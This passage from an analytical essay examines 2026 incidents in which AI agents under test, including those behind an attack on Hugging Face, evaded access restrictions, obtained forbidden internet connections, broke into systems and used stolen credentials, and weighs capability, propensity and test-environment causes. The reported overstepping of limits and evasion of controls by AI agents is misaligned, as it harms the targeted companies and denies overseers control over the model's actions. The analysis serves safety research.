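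Another reading is that the second condition has to be wider, because a model can do serious damage without intending harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. This doesn't refute the 2023 formula, since acting against a developer's intentions counts as misalignment whatever the motive, but it does count against a narrower idea of dangerous propensity. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was safe mainly because it lacked coherent, secret, dangerous goals. A model without such goals could still join an attack on a company because its task was impossible and other agents were already attacking.

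Anthropic's August risk report already counted such behaviour as known misalignment, and the European Union's code of practice covers it as "lawlessness". Under the wider condition, testers have to give models tasks they can't finish within the rules and see what they do, as PropensityBench did in 2025. Testers also have to check how a model behaves when it is unsure whether its target is real.

The remaining possibility is that **the test environment was the decisive cause**. The testers had removed safeguards, set impossible tasks, left connections open or failed to state the limits. The case is strongest for Anthropic's incidents, in which one configuration error accounts for every break-in. The way that rates varied with the circumstances supports it too:

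| Tests | Internet access | What the agents had been told | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym | Forbidden, but the agents obtained it | To use only the assigned flaw | At most about 3.5% |
| Anthropic's reviewed runs | Open by mistake in the affected runs | That there was no internet access | About 0.004% |
| AISI's live tests | Open on purpose | Nothing explicit about prohibited actions online | 8.2%, none successful |

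Mythos 5 was involved in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests, yet the two rates differ by a factor of about 2,000. Differences between models can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Most of Anthropic's runs presumably never gave a model both an open connection and a reason to use it, so they provide little evidence of what a model would do if it had both.

But the environment can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it recognised a real target, while Opus 4.7, also on an open connection, did not. OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack to early May, when agents in training were trying to get around restrictions to finish ordinary tasks, including filling in a spreadsheet. The propensity therefore wasn't limited to hacking tests. Faulty tools, missing files and impossible requests are also common in ordinary work, so a developer can't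 rely on removing them all.

Looking for a single decisive cause is also misleading when several are necessary. If an attack needs capability, propensity and an affordance, removing any one of them prevents it, and people tend to blame whichever is easiest to fix. For Anthropic that was the connection, and for OpenAI it was probably the instructions or the impossible tasks, because the agents were capable enough to overcome the restrictions on their access. The wider second condition seems to best explain the Hugging Face attack and AISI's live tests, while most of Anthropic's runs are better described as accidents in a badly configured environment. The 2023 formula is incomplete for all of these cases because it has no term for affordances.

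### How far the incidents were from extreme harm

None of these events came anywhere near the level of harm that the 2023 paper calls extreme. The known damage consists of stolen data and credentials, compromised servers and the cost of cleaning up.

The 2026 incidents provide limited evidence about the claim that extreme AI risk requires both dangerous capability and misaligned propensity. Only a case of extreme harm in which one condition was missing could refute that claim. A smaller incident in which both were present is consistent with it but hardly tests it. Such an incident also can't show that the capability to break into a company is enough to cause a catastrophe, since an attacker who wanted to shut down a power grid would have many further steps to complete.

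It is also unclear how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of this kind to ask whether agents would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances, but that question was outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. The transcripts contain a few signs of restraint. One agent gained the ability to delete or reboot Hugging Face's servers and held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. This was only one agent among 700, and it would be unwise to rely on the others doing the same.

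Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The small scale of the damage is somewhat reassuring about what the agents were trying to do, but much less so about what they could have done. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at almost the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. They thought an outside process had probably ended the runs, before OpenAI knew about the attack.
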